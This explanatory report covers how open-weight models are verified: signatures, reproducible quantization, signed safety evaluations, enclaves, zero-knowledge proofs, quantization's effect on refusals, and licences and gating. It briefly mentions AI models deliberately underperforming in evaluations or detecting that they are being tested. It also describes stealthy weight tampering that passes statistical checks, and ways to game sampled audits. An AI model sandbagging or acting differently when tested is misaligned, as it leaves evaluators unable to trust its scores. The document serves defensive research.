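Signing is most useful when a user already trusts a publisher but worries about threats between them, such as an impostor, a careless mirror site or a compromised hub. It does little to control misuse, because anyone can run a signed model and ignore or delete the signature. Publishers can also sign safety test results, but the signature would show who reported a result, not whether it was correct.

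### Quantized copies

Whoever makes a quantized copy could sign it, but someone who tampered with the weights during quantization could sign the result too. Checking that a copy is faithful requires repeating the quantization and confirming that the result has the same hash.

Programmers already do this with ordinary software. More than 96% of Debian's Linux packages produce exactly the same bytes when someone else rebuilds them from source. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured how close quantized models come to this standard. The study began with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no weights. For one file in each of the remaining 198, it checked whether the publisher had disclosed everything needed to recreate the file: the full-precision weights, the version of the quantization program, any calibration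 data, and details of how and where the program ran.

None of the 198 repositories passed. In 148 of them, the only thing missing was a record of the quantization program's version and the conditions in which it ran. This is partly because GGUF has no standard field for this information, but few publishers provided it elsewhere either. Only 19 model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual program, and none gave the compiler or the type of processor. The result therefore reflects what publishers disclosed, and someone who guessed the missing details might still be able to reproduce some of the files.

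Liu and Tsai tested this by trying to recreate particular files. The table shows their results for 4-bit copies on an x86 processor, the type Intel and AMD make. A copy counts as recreated only if every array of weights matches exactly.

| Model | Arrays | Matches using the model card alone | Matches with the publisher's exact settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
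| Qwen3.5 4B | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 339 | 170 | 170 |

The card for each of the first four models named only a standard recipe, but the publisher had kept some arrays at higher precision than that recipe specifies. Using the exact settings, which can be read from the finished file, was enough to recreate all four. The standard recipe was correct for the Qwen2.5 model, but its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor of the machine it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations the researchers tried gave a match.

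Quantizing the same model with identical settings can produce different files on different computers. Some processors calculate a × b + c in a single operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, for example, calculating 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 with one rounding gives 0.0088, while rounding the product first turns 5.6088 into 5.61 and gives 0.01. Quantization programs do many such calculations when they search for the best scale for each small block of weights. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the program chooses, which changes the numbers stored in the file.

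The researchers converted the same full-precision file to four formats on both an Apple computer and an x86 machine. Three of the four formats produced different files on the two machines, and the one that matched does not involve a search for scales. When they compiled the program with an option that forces separate rounding, all four matched. The option had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744, which is within the margin of error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not use this option by default, although someone had proposed making it the default.

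Calibration is another obstacle. Many publishers run the model on sample text to learn which weights matter most, then use the results to guide quantization. Liu and Tsai repeated this for one model with the same text and the same release of llama.cpp. None of the 186 sets of results matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was a few thousandths of a percent, but using the new results changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. Publishers therefore have to share the calibration results, not just a link to the sample text.

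### Whether a near match is good enough

If untampered copies differ slightly, a checker might accept small differences and look for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai found that this works against crude tampering. In a 4-bit copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the choice of computer affected about 0.22% of the weights, usually by a tiny amount. Changing one stored number by the smallest possible step typically moved a weight about 20 times as far. A checker could reliably detect random changes to 0.02% of the weights if it knew which two kinds of computer had made the copies. If it had to allow for several kinds, an attacker could alter just under 0.2%, or about two million weights, undetected.

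A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. The researchers made small edits to the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second test also changed the model's answer, but a third did not. The edits passed all three of the researchers' statistical checks. The researchers tested only a few prompts and did not build a full backdoor, but their result shows that a near match can't rule out deliberate tampering.

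Checking only a random sample of the file saves work but has a similar weakness. If an attacker has altered m of the file's N blocks and a checker recreates k blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose the file has a million blocks and the checker wants a 95% chance of catching the attack. If 1,000 blocks are altered, it has to recreate about 3,000. If ten are altered, it needs about 259,000, and if only one is, 950,000. Sampling is least useful against an attacker who makes a few well-chosen edits, so Liu and Tsai recommend recreating the whole file.

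Under their proposal, whoever quantizes a model would sign a record of the original weights' hash, the exact settings, the calibration results, the program and computer used, and the tokenizer and template. Independent volunteers or companies would repeat the process and record in a public log whether the result matched, so ordinary users would only have to check the log.

Every file that the researchers recreated came from the same publisher, so other publishers' copies might be harder or easier to recreate. The method also assumes that the original model is not malicious. If someone has trained a model to turn malicious when quantized, a correct conversion will reproduce the malicious copy exactly. A dishonest publisher could also choose harmful calibration results, which the signed list would record without any check for harm.

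Anyone with the signed original and enough computing power can avoid most of the risk of using a third party's quantized copy by quantizing the model themselves. The original could still have been designed to turn malicious when quantized.

### The cost of checking at load time

If a company checks a model only when it arrives, somebody could alter the files before they are used. The sabotage at ByteDance showed that insiders are a concern. A cautious company might want to check its models every time it loads them, but hashing very large files takes time.

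In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the algorithm. At that speed, hashing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in sequence would take nearly 80 minutes. A faster algorithm would reduce that time, and so would hashing several of Kimi K3's 96 weight files at once, which OpenSSF's standard allows because it lists each file separately.

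Their tool, Sentry, moves the work to the graphics processor that will run the model. The usual hashing method processes data in order because each step depends on the one before it. Sentry instead divides the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes many of them at once, and combines the results in pairs until one hash is left. With SHA-3, a hashing algorithm that ordinary processors handle slowly, this was up to 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. With the more common SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the speedup in the main tests was 1.1 to 30 times. The most efficient version needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

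The publisher has to sign a hash made with Sentry's method, which differs from the ordinary hash of the same file. Sentry also works only on Nvidia's graphics processors. It checks weights and datasets, so settings files and templates would need a separate check. Those files are the easiest to alter, and they are so small that hashing them takes almost no time. A company that finds it too slow to check the weights at every load could at least check the settings files and templates.

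### Provenance statements and bills of materials

A publisher can sign a provenance statement to record how the files were made, which a signature on a list of hashes does not show. One common format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production. Each statement lists one or more files with their hashes and contains a claim about them. For a quantized model, the claim might be that the file was made from weights with a certain hash, using a certain release of llama.cpp. The publisher can attach a Sigstore certificate to the signed statement.

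The framework can also cover a whole process, which for a model might include data preparation, training, testing and quantization. The project's owner specifies the expected steps and who may carry out each one, and the person or system that performs a step signs a record of it. A checker then compares the records with the plan.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of strength for such evidence. McCann describes them as running from a basic record of how someone built the software to isolated builds with review by two people. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA's records have room for calibration results and compiler settings but do not require them. A publisher could comply fully and still leave out the details needed to recreate a quantized model.

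An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as its parent model, training data and software. SPDX and CycloneDX are the main formats for software inventories, and CycloneDX has a version for machine learning. An inventory could help users trace derivative models, since it can name the parent model and users could check the parent's hash. But its accuracy depends on what the publisher enters, and a signature would identify who wrote the inventory without showing that it is complete.

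None of these records shows which hub delivered a file. If a publisher uploads a signed model to two hubs, the signature is identical on both. McCann proposes that each distributor add its own signature when it accepts a file, and that users' software reject files from distributors they have not approved. None of the eight package systems McCann compares combines compulsory signing by both publishers and distributors with checks on the user's machine. The proposal is for software packages in general, but it would suit a model hub that wants to certify that a file has passed its checks. A user who later received the file from a friend could still verify that the hub had accepted it.

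### Adoption by the hubs

Nvidia has gone furthest: since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC. It describes itself as the first major hub to offer signing. The model pages show a "Signed" badge, and users can check a download with OpenSSF's free tool. Nvidia's announcement includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as one example. The signature proves that the copy came from Nvidia, but customers still have to trust that Nvidia obtained the right files from Meta.

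OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using Sigstore and the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to do anything new, and the site displays the result. The article lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the standard but also calls the work an experiment, so it is weak evidence that ordinary Kaggle uploads are now signed.

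Automatic signing makes adoption much easier, but it ties the signature to an account on the hub. OpenSSF suggests that users will no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account, but this requires the hub to have checked that the account belongs to Meta, since an impostor would also receive a valid signature for their own account. Hubs would also have to deal with the name reuse that Unit 42 found. If a certificate contains only the account name, someone who registers a deleted name could obtain signatures that look like the original owner's. Including a permanent account number in the certificate would prevent this.

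On Hugging Face, publishers can sign their commits with a long-lived personal GPG key, and the hub shows a "Verified" badge beside those commits. The badge links a commit to an account, not to a company, so an impostor who registers a key can get one too. The usual download tools don't check these signatures. The OpenSSF standard keeps signatures separate from the model, so a publisher can also upload one as an ordinary file, but users have to find and check it themselves.

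Sigstore designed its software so that hubs such as Hugging Face could check signatures at upload, sign unsigned models and show the result on the model's page. This would help people who read the page, but programs download most models and would not check it. Those programs would need a loader that rejects any model the expected publisher hasn't signed. Someone would have to keep a reliable list of which identity belongs to which publisher, and for now the loader would reject most models on the hub because they are unsigned.

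## Attaching safety evaluation results to a model file

A valid signature can show that Alibaba published a model, but users may also want to know whether anyone has tested it for safety. Hubs can host test results, but most come from the people who made or uploaded the model, and Hugging Face's format has no place to identify the exact files the tester used.

### Scores on a model's page

Many safety evaluation results appear only as text in the model card, which the model's owner writes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but the quality was very uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of a sample of 100 cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Developers say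 least about the risks specific to open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of ten popular open models from 2025 and found that it generally did not report tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model.

Since February 2026, Hugging Face has also accepted structured results. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, each result is an entry in a small file in the model's repository and must include a benchmark, a task and a score. The model's page displays the score, and the benchmark's page has a leaderboard of scores from many models. The system launched with four benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), and Hugging Face still described it as a work in progress in early December.

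The documentation's example benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, so safety results probably still appear mainly as text. Hugging Face could add a safety benchmark to its approved list, but the documentation only tells applicants to get in touch. When Gong asked to register a medical benchmark in *Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*, another user had to work out the procedure from earlier successful requests.

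Owners can post scores for their own models. They can also remove a score they dispute that someone else has proposed by closing the proposal, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard. These powers help against false scores, but an owner can just as easily remove an accurate score showing that a model helps with dangerous requests.

The "verified" badge is stronger because it requires a valid token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source testing framework. Hugging Face once did more testing itself. Its staff ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* now describes in the past tense. Hugging Face's automatic evaluator also proposed adding tokens to its own results, as in *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*.

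The EvalEval Coalition uses "verified" in a different sense. Its *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a shared format for results and a public database covering 22,235 models. The coalition also awards a verified checkmark, which means, according to its *Get a verified checkmark*, that the data came from the organisation's own account. A developer can therefore earn the checkmark by reporting its own score, with no one else running the test.

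### What a record needs to contain

Testers can get very different scores for the same model on the same test. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives the example of Meta's Llama 65B, which has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The coalition attributes such gaps to the settings testers use. A reader can't interpret a score without those settings, and some other details matter just as much:

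| What the record needs | Why | In Hugging Face's result file |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the tested files | Identifies the exact weights, settings and chat template | No field |
| Test and its version | Questions and scoring change | Test required, version optional |
| Settings and system prompt | Can change the model's answers | Optional free-text note |
| Result | The finding itself | One number, required |
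| Tester's identity | Lets readers judge who made the claim | Optional, besides the submitting account |
| Signature | Shows that nobody has edited the record | Optional token, for runs on Hugging Face's service |

The most serious omission is a hash of the tested files. A result file stays in the repository when the owner replaces the weights, so a score from March could appear beside weights uploaded in May. A reader could compare dates in the repository's history, but those dates don't prove which files the tester ran.

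### Signed results and draft standards

The signing tools from the previous section could fill most of these gaps. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, recommends that publishers sign individual claims about a model, including claims that it has a certain property, such as a score on a given test. Such a claim identifies the model by its hash and carries the signature of whoever makes it. Users decide whose signatures to accept, and stop trusting anyone who turns out to have signed a false claim.

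Because the claim is separate from the model, an independent tester can sign one without the developer's permission. If the tester also publishes it in a log that the developer does not control, the developer cannot delete it.

Attaching safety evaluation results to model files is still mostly a plan. OpenSSF's signing format allows extra fields, and in April 2025 Google (2025) announced an effort to extend signing to model cards and evaluation results. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, proposes a more ambitious system. It links signed records for training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so a checker can follow the chain back to the start. However, the draft has no record for evaluation,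 and it expired on 2 October 2026.

Sharif's quantization record would list how much each layer's numbers changed, so checkers could reject models with unusually large errors. This would catch clumsy tampering, but Liu and Tsai's small edits changed a model's answers and still passed statistical checks.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates a working system for an earlier stage, training. Developers submit a training job to a platform, which runs it and signs an inventory of the model, data and settings. This prevents developers from simply writing their own favourable account of the training, but users have to trust the platform's operator because the platform signs everything with a single key.

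### Running the test in secure hardware

A signed result still depends on the tester's honesty. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, reduces that dependence. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware.

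Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design an audit in which the developer and the auditor need not trust each other:

1. The developer can first have an enclave quantize the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and the smaller copy.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and testing program.
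3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, program and questions. It publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When someone later uses the model through an enclave, the enclave checks that its hash matches the audited one before answering.

The team tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks covering knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compared it with the same model on ordinary processors and with a 16-bit version on a graphics processor:

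| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge test | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Graphics processor, 16-bit | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the ordinary 4-core processor without an enclave. The three 4-bit runs also differed because of random sampling, so we can't infer anything about the effect of quantization from the gap between 2.4% and 2.6% toxic replies.

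Most of the cost came from using ordinary processors, and newer hardware should remove much of it. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors reduced speed by only 4–8%. Schnabl and colleagues noted that this mode could not span several graphics processors, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between processors and can attest to the whole system.

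Users still have to trust the hardware's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and a broken one could sign a false result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that users can choose which maker to trust. An attacker would then have to break every maker's enclaves to fool every user, though breaking just one could leak the auditor's secret questions.

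### Proving the computation

The other approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't require trusting hardware. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement is that a model whose weights have a certain hash gave certain answers to certain questions.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a general system for attaching proofs to evaluation results. It turns the model's calculations into a large set of equations that hold only if each step is correct. The developer runs the test normally, makes a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs with the score. Proofs are slow to make but quick to check. A network with 3,600 parameters took 0.3 seconds to prove. For nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters, one proof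 took about 46 minutes to make and 2.7 seconds to check. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needed its own proof, so even a short reply would have taken days to prove without running proofs in parallel.

Later methods handle much larger models. According to *DiFR* (2025), the 2024 system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights and calculations. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured a cryptographic proof for OpenAI's older GPT-2 model on 16 tokens of text. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a claimed value on chosen test sequences, and reports times for sequences of 512 tokens.

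| Work | Model | Proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s |
| zkLLM, in *DiFR* | Llama 2, 13 billion | One pass | 803 s, plus 986 s to commit |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A 13-billion model | 512 tokens | 131 s |

These studies used different machines and their proofs cover different things, so only the broad trend is reliable. At the rate in the last row, a 500-sequence safety test would take about 18 hours to prove, which is slow but possible for a major release.

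Proving only part of the calculation saves more. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a model's run into chunks and have the operator commit to the values passed between them. They then pick a few chunks at random to prove. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory. Two of the five are always the first and last, and the other three come from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 is false, a single audit catches it with probability

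3 / 161 ≈ 1.9%.

It would take 160 independent audits of the same false chunk to have a 95% chance of catching it. The method also offers no guarantee that the weights stay hidden. Its proofs cover a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, so a safety score proved this way would apply to that version. In one evaluation, the converted model chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of 334,705 positions.

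*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids most of the computation by accepting a weaker assumption about how easily a checker can tell false calculations from true ones. Committing to a whole run took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are designed mainly for developers who want to prove something about a model while keeping its weights secret. Open-weight models don't need this, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and repeat the test. But a secure enclave can still keep the test questions secret so developers can't train on them, and a proof lets someone check a result for a model as large as Kimi K3 without the hardware to run it.

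### When the user's copy is not the tested one

Suppose a testing organisation signs a record stating that the model whose weights have the hash 7c1e (shortened here) refused 96% of harmful requests. The record gives the test, system prompt, software settings and chat template. Five users then run what they think of as the same model:

| User's copy | Weights match 7c1e? | What the record establishes |
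|---|---|---|
| Original, as tested | Yes | It refused 96% of the test requests |
| Original with another chat template | Yes | Nothing certain, since the template changes the input |
| Original with different software settings | Yes | Nothing certain, since settings can affect refusals |
| 4-bit copy | No | Nothing certain |
| Copy after further training | No | Nothing certain |

A signed conversion record could prove that the 4-bit copy was made from 7c1e, but not that the copy would get the same safety score. 7c1e's score might still be a reasonable estimate for the copy, depending on how much conversion usually changes safety.

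The evidence on how quantization affects refusals is mixed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some quantization methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 percentage points. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF recipe, never changed them by more than 3 points. In the other audits the paper reviews, quantization made some models refuse more and others less, so a hub could not apply a standard correction for quantization.

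Refusal is also only one aspect of safety. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit models gave more deceptive answers and fulfilled more unsafe requests while still following ordinary instructions well. A converter who checked only that the model remained useful would miss this. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested whether quality measures could stand in for safety measures across 51 combinations of model and quantization method. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

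Settings can matter as much as the file. While a language model writes, its software keeps a store of earlier calculations called the KV cache, which some users compress to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of 320 harmful requests as the precision of this cache fell:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
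| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

The weights were identical in every column, so a hash check would have passed each time. The averages also don't show changes in individual answers. At 4 bits, DeepSeek's refusal rate fell by about 2 points, but it complied with 22 of the 166 requests it had previously refused and refused about 15 it had previously complied with. Someone who needs a model to refuse one particular kind of request can't rely on an overall score.

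Quantization can also undo a developer's attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier work in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the information that developers had made the original forget. A record showing that the information was gone could therefore be accurate for the original model but wrong for the copies most people run.

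Further training can change a model much more, because the person doing it chooses what to change. For an uncensored model, the parent's refusal score is misleading. Hugging Face's leaderboards show only base models by default. This avoids placing a derivative's score beside its parent's without explanation, but it also hides results for the copies that many people run.

### Honest records that mislead

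Enclaves and proofs can certify that a test took place even if the test is poor. South and colleagues accept that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could test a model only on obviously harmful requests, publish a perfect score, and say nothing about requests that disguise their purpose.

A model may also deliberately underperform in evaluations, as Schnabl and colleagues mention. An enclave would record its answers accurately, but the signed result would understate what the model can do. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but a model might still detect that it is being tested.

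Few developers are likely to publish poor results about their own models. Even with an enclave, a developer could run a test 20 times and release only the best result. In Lim and Yong's scheme, a dishonest operator could similarly keep trying until the random sample missed the false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong propose that an outside service record one set of commitments before anyone knows which chunks the operator must prove. Safety testers could likewise register each run publicly before it starts, so that readers would notice if a result was missing.

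It is also unclear whose signature should count. Developers know their models best but have the most to gain from a good score. A tester paid by the developer may want to be hired again. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves the choice to users, which suits a company with its own security staff but gives little help to someone choosing a model at home. A hub could publish a list of accepted testers, but it would have to defend its choices to developers who received bad results.

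No common loader appears to reject models that lack a safety record, and Hugging Face makes evaluation results optional. The coalition suggests that hubs could reject uploads with invalid signatures, but this would not affect a model that nobody had signed or tested. If Hugging Face required a record for each of the roughly 3,700 models it gains a day, most uploaders would probably attach results from whichever test was quickest to run.

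### Why records are still worth having

The weaknesses matter less to people who want the information. The hospital in the earlier example could insist on a result signed by a tester it trusts, for the exact files it will run. It would then know who made the claim and how to repeat the test. With an open-weight model, anyone can repeat the test, so a false record could damage the signer's reputation. If a model later causes harm, investigators can also find out what its publisher had tested and when.

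Converters could solve much of the problem with derivatives by testing their own files. A 500-prompt test of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 300 tokens per prompt, would use 150,000 tokens and cost about 18 cents at Schnabl and colleagues' graphics processor price of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. Grading the answers would add to the cost, and larger models would cost more to run, but a publisher who offers ten quantized versions of a small model could test all ten for a few dollars.

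Hugging Face could encourage this with modest changes, since it can already run tests and issue tokens for them. It would need to record the commit hash of the files it tested and add a safety benchmark to its approved list. It would also have to stop model owners from deleting unfavorable verified scores.

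## Licences and gated downloads as limits on use

Evaluation records help people who want a safe model, while licences and gated downloads are for developers who want to limit what others do with a model. Both kinds of limit rely on the user's cooperation, because nothing in an ordinary model file enforces them.

### How a developer attaches terms

A model's licence terms are usually in a text file in its repository. The uploader also chooses a licence tag for the model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 162 kinds of licence on Hugging Face. If the model is gated, users must also accept the terms before downloading it, which leaves a record of who agreed.

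*The AI Community Building the Future* (2024) found that 65% of Hugging Face's model repositories had no licence. Others have a licence tag but not the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models tagged with one of three common permissive licences and found that only 4.2% of the repositories included the full text. The text contains the permission and its conditions, so the researchers argue that a tag alone may leave users without a valid licence.

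The legal risk to ordinary users is probably small, since a developer who tagged a model "MIT" would struggle to justify suing someone for doing what the MIT licence allows. Missing licence text matters more when the licence forbids certain uses. The audit did not cover such licences, but a user who sees only the tag "openrail" must look up the licence to learn which uses it forbids.

### What the licences forbid

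Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow any use, as long as people who pass on copies keep the licence text and copyright notices. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, add a list of forbidden uses. The "open" versions, called OpenRAIL, otherwise let people use, change and share the model freely. Companies such as Meta write their own licences, which often mix safety rules with commercial ones.

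| Licence | Limits on use | Duties when sharing copies |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the licence and copyright notice |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion, 2022) | Listed uses, including harming minors, giving medical advice and spreading falsehoods to hurt people | Impose the same limits on recipients |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | A separate policy bans uses such as warfare and running critical infrastructure; companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Include the licence and display "Built with Llama" |
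| Gemma (Google, as of 2025) | Listed uses, including sexual chatbots | Give every recipient the agreement |
| Nvidia Open Model License (October 2025) | Rights end if the user weakens a safety guardrail without a similar replacement | Include the licence and a notice |
| OpenMDW-1.1 (Linux Foundation, 2026) | None | Keep the licence and notices |

Some licence clauses depend on control that the developer does not have. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, gives the developer the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, but the downloaded files include no way to do so. Meta can end a user's right to use Llama if they break the licence terms, and the user must then delete the model, but Meta can't check whether they have.

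NVIDIA's *Open Model License Agreement* automatically ends a user's rights if they bypass or weaken a "safety guardrail" in the model without a suitable substitute. Someone who uncensored a model by training it to stop refusing harmful requests would probably lose their rights, although a court might have to decide whether learned refusals count as a guardrail.

Limits can also depend on where the user is. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights from people and companies based in the European Union. One possible motive is to stay outside the EU's AI Act. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, advises American developers who want to do so to contractually exclude use in the EU.

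### Requesting a gated model

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the process for owners and users:

1. The owner switches on access requests and chooses automatic or manual approval. Automatic is the default. The owner can add questions about the user's company, country or purpose, and a box to tick.
2. The user logs in and opens the model's page in a browser. They agree to share their username and email address with the owner, and answer any extra questions. A course guide from the University of Virginia tells students that the form for a small Llama model asks about their intended use.
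3. Under automatic approval, the user gets access at once. Under manual approval, the owner decides.
4. To download the model with a program, the user supplies an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for their account.
5. The owner can withdraw access at any time without notice, which stops further downloads.

Automatic approval collects a name, an email address and a promise, and the documented process includes no check on the answers, so it screens out almost nobody. Hugging Face lists early access to research models as a common use for gating, and a light check may be enough for that.

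Manual approval allows real vetting, but it can be inconsistent. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had obtained the model from Meta's site but could not get it on Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's employees, not Hugging Face, decide such requests by hand, and that "there are models available if you look for them".

The token controls only requests to the hub. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that a user can restrict a token to particular repositories, which limits the damage if someone steals it. Once the files are on a disk, the user needs no token to load them. Exoscale's *deploy gated model* explains that the hosting company needs the customer's token once to import a gated model, then runs the model from its own stored copy. That copy would keep working if the developer later withdrew the customer's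 access on Hugging Face.

Owners of gated models can also block downloads from the EU. Hugging Face infers the user's location from their IP address, but Meta's terms depend on where a person lives or a company has its main office. The check could therefore let through a European firm that downloads a model to a server in Virginia, and it would block an American on holiday in Rome.

### What happens to the copies

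A gated download gives a developer little control over a model once someone has downloaded it, as Meta found with LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta announced this family of language models, which had up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies or tools for fetching them, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. The program llama.cpp began in March 2023, after the leak, as a way to run LLaMA on a laptop. In July, Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most commercial use.

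A little arithmetic shows why a popular gated model is likely to leak. Suppose each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on the files, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n users is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each approved user independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a gated model's weights, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2% with 20 users, 10% with 100, and over 99% with 5,000. Real users differ in how careful they are, but the result does not depend much on the exact numbers. Gating can keep a model within a small group of laboratories, but not when thousands of people use it.

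Today an ungated copy of a gated model is not necessarily a leak. The Llama licence lets people redistribute the model if they include the agreement and display the required credit, and it does not require them to gate their copies. Nvidia's October 2025 licence also allows redistribution. It is unclear how many ungated copies of gated models exist, but a refused applicant needs to find only one. Ollama's library has long offered Llama models without a request form, so someone whom Meta turns down on Hugging Face can often get the same model elsewhere in a few minutes.

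The gate still gives the developer a record of who accepted the terms and when, but this does not identify who leaked a copy, since every approved user receives the same files. A developer could mark each user's copy differently, but Zhu, Li and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on *CryptoTensors*, an encrypted model format, that watermarks may help detect theft but do not prevent it.

### Licence drift

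Restrictions also disappear as people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models to the software that uses them. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face in April 2025, then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python projects that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They kept only projects with code that runs a model, rather than just mentioning one, which left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

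The team sorted the licences into categories, such as permissive, non-commercial and AI-specific, and compared those on either side of each step. They counted a conflict when the later licence did not comply with the earlier one.

| Step | Links compared | Conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 13,921 | 17.5% |
| Model to GitHub project | 362,424 | 128,568 | 35.5% |
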